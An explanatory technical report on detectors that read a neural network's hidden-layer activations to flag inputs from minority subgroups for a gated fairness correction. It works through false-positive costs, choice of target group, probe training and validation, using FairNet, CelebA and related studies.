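# Detecting minority-subgroup inputs from a network's hidden layers, and the cost of false positives

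## What these detectors are for and how their errors are counted

A neural network that classifies photographs, text or records can work well for most people and badly for one group. One remedy is to attach a second, much smaller classifier, called a detector, to the network's internal layers. The detector estimates whether each input belongs to a particular subgroup, and the system applies a correction only to the inputs it flags. A detector misses some members of the subgroup, who then get no correction, and flags some people outside it, who then get a correction meant for the subgroup. *FairNet* (Zhou, Liu and Jiang, 2025) describes the best-documented system of this kind, and its experiment on photographs of faces serves as a running example here.

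### How a good average hides a failing group

Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so as to lower its average error over a large set of examples. A small group contributes little to that average. If the group makes up a share p of the examples, then

average error = (1 − p) × majority error + p × minority error.

If p = 5%, cutting the minority's error rate from 25% to 5% would be a large gain for the people concerned, but it would improve the average by only one percentage point. Cutting the majority's error rate by 1.05 points would improve the average just as much. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, named this pattern representation disparity. They gave the example of speech recognisers, which can be accurate overall but poor on minority accents. They also showed that the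 disparity can grow over time, because badly served users leave and the next round of training data contains even fewer of them.

Networks also learn spurious correlations, which are shortcuts that work for most training examples and fail for the rest. The standard example is CelebA, a set of 202,599 celebrity photographs, each with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "Male", "Blond Hair" and "Eyeglasses". About 15% of the people in it are blond, and only about 6% of those are men. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) trained a network on CelebA to tell blond hair from dark. Its accuracy was 94.8% on average but 41.1% on the group where it did worst. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs showed blond men. Yet the network classified at least 99.9% of the training photographs correctly in every group, so it had in effect memorised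 the rare cases without learning anything that carried over to new ones.

The problem persists in current work. In *CIFA*, Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026) trained networks to classify gender, then searched for the combination of demographic traits and conditions, such as lighting or image quality, on which each network scored lowest. One network scored 98.94% on CelebA overall and 91.43% on its worst combination. On another face collection, UTKFace, the same design scored 92.34% overall and 65.91% on its worst combination. Searching many small groups for the lowest score exaggerates such gaps somewhat, because some small group will score badly by chance, so Aslam and colleagues excluded the smallest groups.

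Having few training examples from a group does not by itself make a model perform poorly on that group, however. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) removed the disadvantaged group from the training data and measured the gap between groups in the share of positive cases that the model found. The gap grew significantly in only two of eight comparisons. Corrupting the labels widened it far more. In a set of chest X-rays, leaving out all the women raised the gap from 0.01 to 0.06, while relabelling every woman with a disease as healthy raised it to 0.48. Detecting members of a group does not correct wrong labels, and a correction trained on those labels would probably reproduce their errors.

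### From a photograph to a flag

Zhou and colleagues reversed the usual CelebA task. Their network predicts the label "Male", and blond hair is the sensitive attribute, the property that defines the groups. Blond people are the minority group, and hair colour stands in for something like race. Paid annotators assigned the labels, which *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes as inconsistent and partly inaccurate.

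The network takes a photograph of 64 by 64 pixels, cuts it into 16 square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Eight layers then rework those lists one after another, each combining information across patches. A final step converts the result into "male" or "not male". The eight layers are the hidden layers, and the numbers that a layer produces for a photograph are its activations. Training shaped them for predicting "Male", but they usually carry much other information about the picture, such as hair colour.

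A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input and predicts some property from them. Alain and Bengio introduced the simplest kind in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), as a tool for finding out what the separate layers of a network contribute. The detector in FairNet is a probe with a practical job:

1. The network processes the photograph and produces activations at a chosen hidden layer.
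2. The detector converts those activations into a score between 0 and 1, where a high score means that the person is probably blond.
3. If the score exceeds a fixed threshold, the system flags the photograph.
4. For a flagged photograph, a small trained addition to the network's weights switches on before the network gives its answer. An unflagged photograph gets the original network's answer.

The detector is necessary because group membership is usually not recorded in the inputs a network receives in use. For example, a photograph usually has no label giving the person's hair colour, and a loan application may not state the applicant's race.

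### Why the correction needs a switch

One could skip the detector and apply the correction to everybody. Zhou and colleagues tried this on CelebA, and overall accuracy fell from 95.8% for the uncorrected network to 94.1%. On a test set of 19,962 photographs, 1.7 points comes to about 340 additional errors. With the detector switching the correction on and off, accuracy was 95.9%. (The 0.1-point edge over the uncorrected network is within the variation between training runs.)

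*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this kind of loss "levelling down", which means closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off. This does nothing directly for anyone else, and it can also leave every group worse off. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) describes a method that adjusted decision thresholds until the groups' error rates matched, but achieved this by lowering accuracy for every subgroup by a similar amount. Lowering accuracy in this way may be unacceptable in medicine, and *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) sets the stricter aim that no group's performance should fall.

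Still, using a detector to switch a correction on is worthwhile only when the correction helps the minority but does some harm to the majority. Aslam and colleagues retrained their UTKFace network in several ways, each of which changed its behaviour for everyone. Training that concentrated on the group with the highest error raised accuracy on the worst combination from 65.91% to 72.73%, but lowered overall accuracy from 92.34% to 89.41%. Giving rare groups more weight raised accuracy on the worst combination to 74.19% and overall accuracy to 92.70%. Where a correction like this is available, a detector adds errors and complexity for little benefit.

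### Counting the detector's errors

At a threshold of 0.5, the detector that Zhou and colleagues trained flagged 94.1% of blond people and 3.45% of everyone else. The following counts are calculated from those published rates for a group of 1,000 people, 150 of them blond, and rounded to whole people.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond (minority) | 141 | 9 | 150 |
| Not blond (majority) | 29 | 821 | 850 |
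| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Four quantities come straight out of the table:

- The base rate is the minority's share of all inputs, 150 out of 1,000, or 15%.
- The detector's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of minority inputs that it flags, 141 out of 150, or 94%.
- The detector's false positive rate (FPR) is the share of majority inputs that it flags, 29 out of 850, or about 3.4%.
- Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really belong to the minority, 141 out of 170, or 83%.

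The false positive rate is easily confused with the share of flags that are wrong. Here the detector wrongly flags 29 of the 850 people in the majority, a false positive rate of 3.4%. It flags 170 people in total, so those 29 errors make up 17% of its flags.

### The task model has errors too

The main network, or task model, has its own true and false positive rates, separate from the detector's. For the task "Male", the task model's false positive rate is the share of women it labels male, while the detector's is the share of people without blond hair whom it flags as blond.

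The detector and the network can make errors separately or together. If the detector flags a dark-haired woman, that is a false positive, but her label is still right if the corrected network labels her "not male". If the detector misses a blond man and the uncorrected network labels him "not male", both have made an error, and flagging him might have corrected the label. A false positive therefore does not always cause a wrong prediction, and its harm depends on what the correction does to the person flagged by mistake.

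To judge the whole system, researchers usually report overall accuracy alongside two measures of the task model's results. Worst-group accuracy (WGA) is the accuracy on whichever group has the lowest:

WGA = minimum over all groups of (correct predictions in the group ÷ size of the group).

Equalized odds difference (EOD) compares the task model's error rates between the two groups:

EOD = ½ × (gap in true positive rate + gap in false positive rate).

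In an invented example, a network recognises 98% of dark-haired men as male but only 80% of blond men, and mislabels 2% of dark-haired women and 1% of blond women. The gaps are 18 points and 1 point, so the EOD, their average, is 9.5 points. A lower EOD means the network's performance is more equal, but not necessarily better, because a network that performs equally badly on both groups has an EOD of zero. The EOD therefore needs to be reported with an accuracy figure.

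WGA can depend heavily on how the groups are defined. Zhou and colleagues use two groups, blond and not blond. Sagawa and colleagues cross the attribute with the task label and get four: blond men, blond women, dark-haired men and dark-haired women. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) also uses four. According to the counts in *ExMap* (2024), CelebA's test set contains 2,480 blond women and 180 blond men. A network that labelled every blond person "not male" would be right about 93% of them but wrong about every blond man. Its WGA could be as high as 93% over two groups, but would be zero over four.

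The same counts suggest that Zhou and colleagues computed WGA over four groups on CelebA, despite their stated definition. They report a WGA of 77.9% for the uncorrected network. If that were its accuracy on all 2,660 blond people, it would have made about 588 errors among them. Only 180 of those people are men, so it would have misclassified at least 408 blond women, about one in six. That would be strange, because blond hair is associated with being female in this dataset, which should make those photographs easy to classify. The 77.9% seems more likely to be the accuracy on blond men alone, but this is an inference from the counts, and their paper does not settle it.

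### Earlier detectors

The idea of correcting only flagged cases is older than the use of activations. Lohia, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2018), in *Bias Mitigation Post-processing for Individual and Group Fairness*, built a detector for decisions such as lending that used a person's ordinary input features rather than the model's internals. To train it, they took people from the disadvantaged group, changed only the protected attribute (such as sex) in each record, and measured how far the model's score moved. The detector learned to recognise the people whose scores moved most. In use, it examined only people already recorded as members of the disadvantaged group, so it did not have to infer group membership. Anyone it flagged received the decision the model would have given them as a member of the advantaged group.

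In 2025 two teams moved the detector inside the network. *FairSteer* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) trained a linear probe on the activations of language models to recognise when a model was about to give a stereotyped answer. When the probe detects bias, the system shifts the activations in a direction associated with neutral answers; otherwise it leaves them unchanged. The probe's accuracy was above 90% in the middle layers. It detects biased behaviour regardless of whom the question concerns, whereas the FairNet detector estimates group membership. FairNet's detector will therefore flag a blond woman even when the network already classifies her correctly.

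## Deciding which inputs the detector should flag

The labels used to train a detector determine what it will flag, so its builders have to choose a target first. There are three main candidates:

- **Minority membership.** The input belongs to the less common group, such as blond people in CelebA.
- **Membership of the worst-served group.** The input belongs to the group on which the task model is least accurate.
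- **Biased behaviour.** The model is about to treat this particular input differently because of its sensitive attribute. FairSteer's probe has a target of this kind.

The minority group may not be the group with the worst results. Zhou and colleagues call their module a "bias detector", but they train it on labels of minority membership. They argue that correcting the minority raises worst-group accuracy, and they note that this assumes the two groups are the same.

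The smaller subgroup is not always the one on which a network is less accurate. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to recognise an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. The test set had more images of patients over 60 than of younger patients (12,229 against 10,032), yet the network's accuracy was 84% on the older group and 91% on the younger. A detector for the smaller age group would have applied the correction to the patients on whom the network was already more accurate.

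The worst-served group may not match any recorded attribute either. Bissoto and colleagues also sorted the X-rays into 15 clusters, using features from a separate image model together with the network's predictions. The lowest accuracy for any recorded attribute they examined was 80%, for patients with fluid in the lungs, while the lowest for any cluster was 61%. In that cluster the network found 98% of the enlarged hearts but recognised only 2% of the others as not enlarged, and none of the recorded patient or image attributes explained why.

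Biased behaviour varies within a group. In the test that Lohia and colleagues used, changing the recorded sex might change the model's score a lot for one woman and hardly at all for another. A large change can still leave the final decision correct, and the model can be wrong about someone for reasons unrelated to the attribute, so a detector of biased behaviour can flag correct decisions and miss errors.

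### When the smallest group is not the disadvantaged one

In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) show what can happen when software infers disadvantage from group size. They obtained 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario, Canada, and trained a model to predict whether a student would complete their programme in the allowed time, using information available at enrolment. Colleges use such predictions to decide which students advisers should contact, and students predicted to succeed are left off the list.

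The researchers trained the model on half of the records. They used a quarter to calibrate its probabilities and configure six fairness methods, and kept the remaining 42,138 for testing. All six methods adjust the model's outputs without changing the model. None of them uses hidden layers, but correcting the results of only some students still requires deciding whose results should change, as it would with a detector.

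The table gives the results for residency, with the share of each group that the model predicted would succeed.

| Method | What it does | Predictions changed | Domestic | International |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (calibrated model) | | | 75.6% | 91.6% |
| GetFair | Moves the single threshold that applies to everyone | 942 | 79.4% | 91.6% |
| Decoupled classifiers | Fits a separate adjustment for each group | 0 | 75.6% | 91.6% |
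| Reject option | Decides uncertain cases in favour of the disadvantaged group | 1,141 | 71.3% | 92.1% |
| Modification with bias scores | Reverses predictions that have a high "bias score" | 76 | 75.6% | 91.2% |
| Bias mitigation | Replaces predictions that seem to depend on the attribute, in the disadvantaged group only | 706 | 75.6% | 95.6% |
| Group-balanced conformal prediction | Sets a threshold for each group so that about half are predicted to succeed | 15,485 | 47.0% | 43.6% |

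Reject option and bias mitigation both widened the gap, from 16 points to about 21 and 20 respectively. Both methods require a designated disadvantaged group, and McConvey and colleagues implemented them to use the smallest group. The test set held 17,738 international students and 24,400 domestic ones, so the favourable corrections went to international students, who already had the higher rate of predicted success. All 706 predictions that bias mitigation changed were for international students, and this held in each of 20 runs with different random seeds.

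These corrections were favourable only in a narrow sense, because a struggling student gains nothing from a prediction of success. With bias mitigation, the model predicted success for 77.3% of the international students who did not complete their programme, up from 56.3%. By this report's calculation from the published rates, about 580 of the 706 changed predictions were for these students, who would have dropped off the advisers' list.

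McConvey and colleagues then reran both methods, this time defining the disadvantaged group as the one with the lowest rate of predicted success. Reject option favoured domestic students, and the gap narrowed from 16.1 points to 8.6. Bias mitigation changed no predictions, because its internal checks only worked when the group to be corrected was a numerical minority.

However, measuring the disparity did not settle which group was disadvantaged. Domestic students had the lower rate of predicted success, but the model was more likely to overlook a struggling international student (56.3%) than a struggling domestic one (43.8%). Under the new rule, reject option lowered the chance of being overlooked to 46.2% for struggling international students and raised it to 49.9% for struggling domestic students. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the college wants the predictions for. McConvey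 and colleagues describe the new rule as another proxy and do not claim that it is the fair one.

### Very small groups and bias scores

The same study shows how little anyone can learn about a very small group. The college's records put students with non-binary identities, students who declined to answer and students with missing data into one category, "unknown gender", with 154 students in all and 42 in the test set. The calibrated model recognised 66.7% of the successful students in this category, compared with 96.6% of successful women and 93.1% of successful men, but the 95% interval for the 66.7% figure ran from 43% to 88%.

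The published rates correspond to correctly predicting success for 12 of the 18 students who succeeded and wrongly predicting it for 7 of the 24 who did not. Reject option raised these counts to 13 and 10. The increase from 66.7% to 72.2% was therefore one more successful student recognised, while advisers would fail to contact three more struggling students. Decoupled classifiers and bias mitigation changed nothing for this group.

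Of the six methods, bias mitigation comes closest to targeting biased behaviour, because it estimates how each student's prediction would change if the attribute were different. Modification with bias scores rates each prediction differently. McConvey and colleagues' version first estimates the student's group from the predicted probability of success. The score is large when that estimate has high confidence and the prediction is close to the decision threshold. The method then reverses every prediction whose score exceeds a cut-off, set to keep the gap between groups small without losing too much accuracy.

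For gender, the method nearly closed the gap in the share of successful students it recognised, reaching 99.8% for women and 99.5% for men, but it did so by predicting success for almost everyone. Among unsuccessful students, the share predicted to succeed rose from 56.1% to 83.7% for women and from 40.6% to 73.4% for men. For residency, the method could meet the strictest limit on the gap only by predicting failure for every student. The score may be part of the problem, because the model can guess a student's gender confidently and make a borderline prediction without gender having influenced that prediction.

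This evidence comes from one college and a replica model. McConvey and colleagues had no access to the college's commercial system, so they trained a model of the same general type and could not check whether its predictions matched. They also counted students who transferred to other institutions or withdrew for lack of money as failures. They expect misdirected corrections to recur elsewhere, but not the exact error rates.

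### What FairNet's benchmarks flag

Zhou and colleagues tested FairNet on three public datasets, and each gives the detector something different to find.

| Dataset | Task | What the detector flags |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Is the person in the photograph male? | Blond hair |
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | Negation words such as "not" and "never" in the second sentence |
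| HateXplain | Is a social media post hateful, offensive or normal? | Posts that concern African Americans, or women |

Researchers use blond hair and negation because both are spuriously correlated with the answer, though neither is a protected attribute. For example, a network may learn to answer "contradiction" whenever a sentence contains "not". That fault is worth correcting, but the group it involves is made up of sentences, not people. A list of words would also find most of those sentences without access to hidden layers.

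HateXplain's race and gender labels describe what a post is about, not who wrote it. A detector trained on them would flag a white author's post about Black people but not a Black author's post about football. This is a sensible target if the worry is that the model misclassifies posts about certain groups, but the wrong one if the worry is that it wrongly removes posts by Black authors.

The benchmarks therefore show that a small classifier can use activations to detect hair colour, negation and subject matter, which are all visible in the input. If a loan application does not state the applicant's race, a detector would have to infer it from indirect signs such as a postcode. Race and gender are also partly social categories, which such signs may not capture. Success on the three benchmarks is only weak evidence that a detector could infer them.

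### When the worst group combines an attribute with a task label

CelebA also shows why flagging an attribute can be too blunt. *ExMap* lists how many photographs fall into each combination of hair colour and gender:

| | Training | Validation | Test | All | Share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, not blond | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 | 89,931 | 44.4% |
| Men, not blond | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 | 82,685 | 40.8% |
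| Blond women | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 | 28,234 | 13.9% |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 182 | 180 | 1,749 | 0.9% |
| Total | 162,770 | 19,867 | 19,962 | 202,599 | 100% |

The counts add up to the full dataset, and *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection* (2022) gives the same share of blond men in the training data, 0.85%. (The last two columns are this report's sums.)

Blond people are an attribute group, defined by one property. Blond men are a combined group, defined by that attribute and the task label, "Male". Papers differ on which group they call the minority. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) uses the word only for blond men, whereas Zhou and colleagues use it for all blond people.

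A perfect detector of blond hair would flag 2,660 people in the test set, of whom 2,480 (93%) are women and only 180 are men. If the uncorrected network's worst-group accuracy of 77.9% refers to blond men, as seems likely, the network mislabels about 40 of them. The correction would then switch on for all 2,660 people to reach those 40 or so men and any blond women the network mislabels. This can still be worthwhile, but only if the correction does very little harm to accuracy on blond women.

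To find blond men directly, the detector would have to tell men from women, which is the task the network is already failing at for blond people. If the detector could do this reliably, its answer could replace the network's. Flagging only blond people whom the network labels "not male" would not help much either, because the system would flag nearly all of the 2,480 women along with the 40 or so mislabelled men.

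In other datasets, no single value of the attribute identifies the inputs that the network handles badly. *HSFM* (Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of Waterbirds, a dataset of pictures of birds pasted onto backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. Networks learn to rely on the background, so they do badly on landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. A detector of water backgrounds would flag the difficult landbirds along with many easy waterbirds, and it would miss the waterbirds on land.

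### A gap between groups may have its cause elsewhere

Even a large, well-measured gap between groups does not show that the correction should target those groups. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones et al., 2025) builds on the case of a chest X-ray model that diagnosed one sex more accurately than the other. Balancing the numbers of men and women in the training data had not helped. Researchers later found that the X-rays of men and women differed in how often they showed chest drains and ECG wires, which the model was using as shortcuts to a diagnosis.

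Alloula and colleagues built the same pattern into four datasets of images and text. In each, a shortcut gave the right answer for 95% of the training examples in one group and 80% in the other, but for only half of the test examples. They then applied four standard methods for reducing bias and varied which groups each method was set to treat equally.

Correcting on the two groups that showed the gap lowered overall performance in 10 of 16 experiments. The arithmetic makes this unsurprising for methods that reweight the training data. However one weights the two groups, the shortcut still works for between 80% and 95% of the examples, so the network still learns it. Grouping by the shortcut and the task label together worked much better. Averaged over the two reweighting methods, accuracy on the worse-served of the original two groups was about 71% without correction, 69% when the methods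 used those groups, and 78% when they used the shortcut and the label. (The drop from 71% to 69% is within the variation between runs.)

These conditions were artificial, since the researchers knew the shortcut because they had put it there. The methods also changed the whole network in training, whereas a gated correction acts only on flagged inputs. But a gated correction also has to learn from some set of groups, and there is no obvious reason it would avoid the problem. In the X-ray case, detecting chest drains would probably have been more useful than detecting the patient's sex.

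### Measure first, then define the flag

The target should follow from measurements of the task model. A workable order is:

1. **Measure accuracy by group.** Take a labelled test sample and compute the task model's accuracy for every attribute group and for every combination of attribute and task label. Report the number of people and an interval with each figure, since a group of 42 can support almost no conclusion. Clustering can reveal badly served groups that nobody has recorded.

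2. **Choose the error that matters.** Overall accuracy can hide opposite problems. In the college data, one group had the lower rate of predicted success and the other had more of its struggling students overlooked.

3. **Look for the cause of the gap.** *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) points out that even the best possible predictor can perform unequally across groups whose data differ. It helps to add a measure that does not depend on how common the condition is, such as the chance that the model ranks a random patient who has it above a random patient who does not. In the X-ray study by Bissoto and colleagues, that chance was 83% for patients over 60 and 88% for younger ones, so the age gap persists. For Black patients accuracy was 83%, against 87% overall, but the ranking measure was 86% for both. Their lower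 accuracy may have more to do with how common the condition is among them, or with the model's threshold.

4. **Check that a correction can help.** Poor results do not guarantee room for improvement. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025), some of the subgroups with the worst initial results barely improved when they made up more of the training data.

5. **Define the flag.** If the model does badly across a whole attribute group, flag that attribute. If it does badly only on one combination of attribute and label, work out how many well-served people the flag would also catch, and compare the detector with retraining the whole network. If the cause is something other than group membership, flag the cause. Bissoto and colleagues found many pacemakers in one of their worst clusters, and retrained the network to do better on that cluster. On the 200 test images with pacemaker annotations,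 balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on patients with and without the condition) rose from 70.0% to 73.2% for pacemaker cases, and nobody had to infer anything about a patient's race, sex or age.

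## Training a detector on hidden layers

Once its builders have chosen what it should flag, a detector is an ordinary classifier whose inputs happen to be activations. The task network comes first, and Zhou and colleagues trained theirs on its own task before adding anything to it. Building the detector then takes four steps:

1. **Record the activations.** Run inputs with known group labels through the trained network and save the numbers that one hidden layer produces.
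2. **Pool them.** A layer produces a separate list of numbers, or vector, for each patch of a photograph or each piece of a text. Combine these into one vector per input.
3. **Fit a small classifier.** Train it to predict the group label from the pooled vector.
4. **Validate it.** Measure the detector's true and false positive rates on inputs that played no part in training.

Validation is easy to get wrong. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, made sentences by putting words such as "man" or "woman" into 340 fixed contexts. They kept all versions of a context on the same side of the split between training and test data, so that no probe was tested on a near-copy of a sentence it was trained on. When they ran their statistical test on pure noise, splitting one sample five ways and counting the results as five independent tests gave a false detection 22% to 37%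 of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

### Pooling and classifying in FairNet

The simplest way to pool is to take the average. Zhou and colleagues use attention pooling, in which the detector learns how much weight to give each part of the input. For a layer that produces N vectors, h₁ to h_N, the calculation is:

rᵢ = vᵀ tanh(W hᵢ + b)

aᵢ = exp(rᵢ) ÷ [exp(r₁) + … + exp(r_N)]

pooled vector = a₁h₁ + … + a_N h_N

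Here hᵢ is the activation vector for part i, such as one patch of the photograph. Training adjusts the numbers in the matrix W and the vectors b and v. The function tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1, and multiplying by vᵀ combines the results into a single relevance score, rᵢ. The second line turns the scores into weights aᵢ that are positive and add up to 1. With only two patches, scores of 2 and 0 give weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so a patch full of hair could count for much more than a patch of background.

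The pooled vector then enters a very small network with one or two hidden layers of its own. Its last step is the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), which converts any number into a score p between 0 and 1. Training lowers the binary cross-entropy loss, averaged over the labelled inputs:

loss = −[s log p + (1 − s) log(1 − p)]

The label s is 1 for a member of the minority and 0 for anyone else, so only one of the two terms in the loss applies to each input. For a blond person, the loss is 0.11 if the score is 0.9 and 2.3 if the score is 0.1. If the minority is rare, the builders can give its members extra weight in the loss, but this raises scores, which changes what a given threshold means. When there are several sensitive attributes, Zhou and colleagues train a separate detector for each.

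A plain linear probe is simpler. It averages the vectors and computes

p = σ(wᵀh̄ + c),

where h̄ is the average, w holds one weight for each number in it, and c is a constant. It can separate two groups only with a flat boundary, whereas FairNet's detector can learn a curved one.

Zhou and colleagues do not report a linear probe's performance on their data, but results from another paper suggest that it might have done nearly as well. In *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of probe to recover people's group membership from networks that process tables of data. They measured AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random member of one group higher than a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. On Adult, a census dataset used to predict income, the linear probe, the decision trees and the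 neural networks all scored 0.93. On a Dutch census dataset, the linear probe scored 0.75 and the others 0.77.

A nonlinear probe can be much more accurate than a linear one if the network stores the information in a form that a linear probe can't easily read. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, probed a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. A linear probe was 74% accurate at identifying whether a square was black, white or empty, and a nonlinear one was 89% accurate. The linear probe reached 99% when it instead had to identify whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Training both kinds takes little compute, so a developer can try both and keep the nonlinear one only if it does better on held-out data.

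### Which layer to read

FairNet's detectors typically read an intermediate layer. Zhou and colleagues don't report accuracy by layer, but studies of language models do. *It's How You Ask* (2026) probed all 28 layers of Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, for the gender suggested by the name at the end of a message. Accuracy was at chance (50%) on the initial word embeddings, peaked at 71.7% at layer 5, and stayed between 61% and 68% in most later layers. Accuracy was much higher for a gender-associated feature of the wording, peaking at 98.8%, also at layer 5.

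Attributes that users state plainly are even easier to detect. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) wrote messages in which simulated users stated their age, gender, race or socio-economic status, and trained probes on three other small language models. All the probes reached 100% accuracy within the first half of the layers. Before reading the activations, the researchers added an unfinished sentence such as "I think the race of this user is". A detector that used this method would have to process the extra text for every input.

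In networks trained on medical images, sensitive attributes can still be detected in the final features. Parikh and colleagues trained networks to recognise two conditions in chest X-rays, then probed the features used for the final classification. The best probe predicted the sensitive attribute, which appears to have been the patient's sex, with an AUC of 0.98.

The best layer depends on the model and on how plainly the input reveals the attribute. A reasonable procedure is to fit a linear probe at every layer and choose the earliest layer where accuracy is close to the best, because detecting the subgroup early leaves more of the network available for the correction. The final accuracy figure should then come from fresh data, since the highest of 28 scores is partly luck and would overstate how well the detector works.

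### When the wording alone is enough

A probe may be highly accurate only because the attribute is obvious in the input. Garg tested this on published probes that read four user attributes from the activations of Llama-2-Chat, an older language model, as it processed conversations. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat itself had written these conversations while playing users with given attributes. Garg trained a simple classifier on counts of words and letter sequences in the same conversations, without using any activations.

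| Attribute | Published probe | Wording, both sources | Wording, Llama-2-Chat only | Wording, trained on GPT-3.5 and tested on Llama-2-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% | 93% | 88% |
| Gender | 94% | 92% | 77% | 76% |
| Education | 96% | 97% | | |
| Socio-economic status | 97% | 96% | 97% | 90% |

(The data contained no Llama-2-Chat conversations for education.)

The wording classifier did about as well as the probes on every attribute, so the probes' accuracy does not show that the model represents its user internally, although the model may still do so. A word counter might be enough for a detector, as with the negation words in MultiNLI.

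The last column shows how the classifier scored on conversations from a source it had not trained on. Garg attributes the drop partly to differences in how the two models write. That seems right for age and socio-economic status. But for gender, the classifier scored only 77% even when its training and test conversations both came from Llama-2-Chat, so those conversations probably contain fewer clues to gender.

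Garg calls the accuracy available from simple features of the input the floor, and measures how far a probe rises above it:

share of headroom = (probe − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the best score that the full input could support, which Garg sets to 100% where it is unknown. Some probes do well by this measure. One set, trained on true and false comparisons of numbers, was 97% accurate at telling true statements about Spanish–English translations from false ones. A wording classifier trained on the same comparisons and tested on the same translations scored 49%, so the probes covered (97 − 49) ÷ (100 − 49), or 94%, of the headroom between that score and the ceiling. The test was demanding because wording learned from the comparisons didn't help with the translations. A detector's builders could run a similar test by training on data from one hospital or website and testing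 on data from another.

Hewitt and Liang proposed an older check, the control task, in 2019. Researchers give each word a random label, keep that label wherever the word occurs, and train the same probe to predict it. If the probe does nearly as well on random labels as on real ones, much of its accuracy comes from memorisation. Even a linear probe can memorise. The one in *It's How You Ask* had 3,072 weights but only 2,068 examples, so it could fit almost any labelling of its training data, and only its accuracy on held-out prompts was worth reporting.

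### Misleading and missing cues

A probe can classify its validation data perfectly and still assign people to the wrong group later. Neplenbroek and colleagues took the probes that had scored 100% on users' introductions and applied them to longer conversations, in which simulated users asked about food, drinks, hobbies and character traits. Some topics were neutral, and others, such as miso soup, were stereotypically associated with a group.

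When users had not mentioned their race, the probe on Google's Gemma 2 predicted "Asian" in 98.8% of conversations about stereotypically Asian topics, compared with 7.4% of neutral conversations. For Llama 3.1, the figures were 24.6% and zero. Stating the attribute helped, but when users gave their gender and then discussed topics stereotypically associated with another gender, the probe on Llama 3.1 still assigned the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time.

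A detector trained this way would tend to produce more false positives for members of the majority whose interests or circumstances resemble a stereotype of the minority. An average false positive rate would hide this difference.

An input may also contain no cue to the subgroup. Hai and Li probed six language models for gender, race, religion and age. When every sentence contained a word that gave the attribute away, AUC was close to 1.0 throughout. When only about 30% of sentences contained such a word, and the researchers assigned the rest to groups at random, AUC fell to about 0.70.

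Most of that fall is unavoidable. Suppose that a share α of inputs contains a cue, the same share in both groups, and that the cue is unmistakable. Take one person from each group. If either input contains a cue, a good detector can rank the pair correctly. If neither does, which happens with probability (1 − α)², it has to guess and will be right half the time. So

best possible AUC = 1 − ½(1 − α)².

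With α = 0.3, this gives 0.755. (The formula is a simplified case of Hai and Li's, for groups that are very far apart.) If inputs without a cue fall midway between the groups, Hai and Li's proof also covers nonlinear probes, so a more elaborate detector would not help.

CelebA is close to the easy end of this range, and a detector of applicants' race from loan forms would be near the other.

Small test samples add a further difficulty. If a detector is only guessing, its measured AUC will still vary around 0.5, with a standard deviation of

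√[(n₁ + n₀ + 1) ÷ (12 n₁n₀)],

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of people tested in each group. With 50 in each, that is 0.058. An AUC of 0.55 from such a sample is compatible with a useless detector, but also with a modestly useful one, and Hai and Li recommend describing such a result as underpowered.

### Whether the network uses what the probe finds

Being able to read an attribute from a network's activations does not show that the network relies on it. Parikh and colleagues point out that features useful for the task may be more common in one group. If a disease affects more men than women, signs of the disease carry some information about sex, and a network can use those signs without treating men and women differently.

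Finding out whether a network uses an attribute requires changing its activations and observing the output. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) combines probes for race and ethnicity with such interventions on individual units inside language models. Neplenbroek and colleagues added a probe's weights to the activations. Pushing the model towards the gender, race or other group that a user had stated made it mention that group more often. The model still made assumptions when pushed towards "no information", and its answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

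A detector can identify members of a group even if the network does not use the information that distinguishes them, because the activations only need to contain that information. Whether the network uses it matters when correcting the network's errors. If the network does not use hair colour, removing hair colour from its activations will not fix its errors on blond people.

### Networks trained to hide an attribute

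Some fairness methods train a network so that the sensitive attribute can't be predicted from its activations. A detector attached to such a network would have little usable signal, although the activations may still contain information about the attribute.

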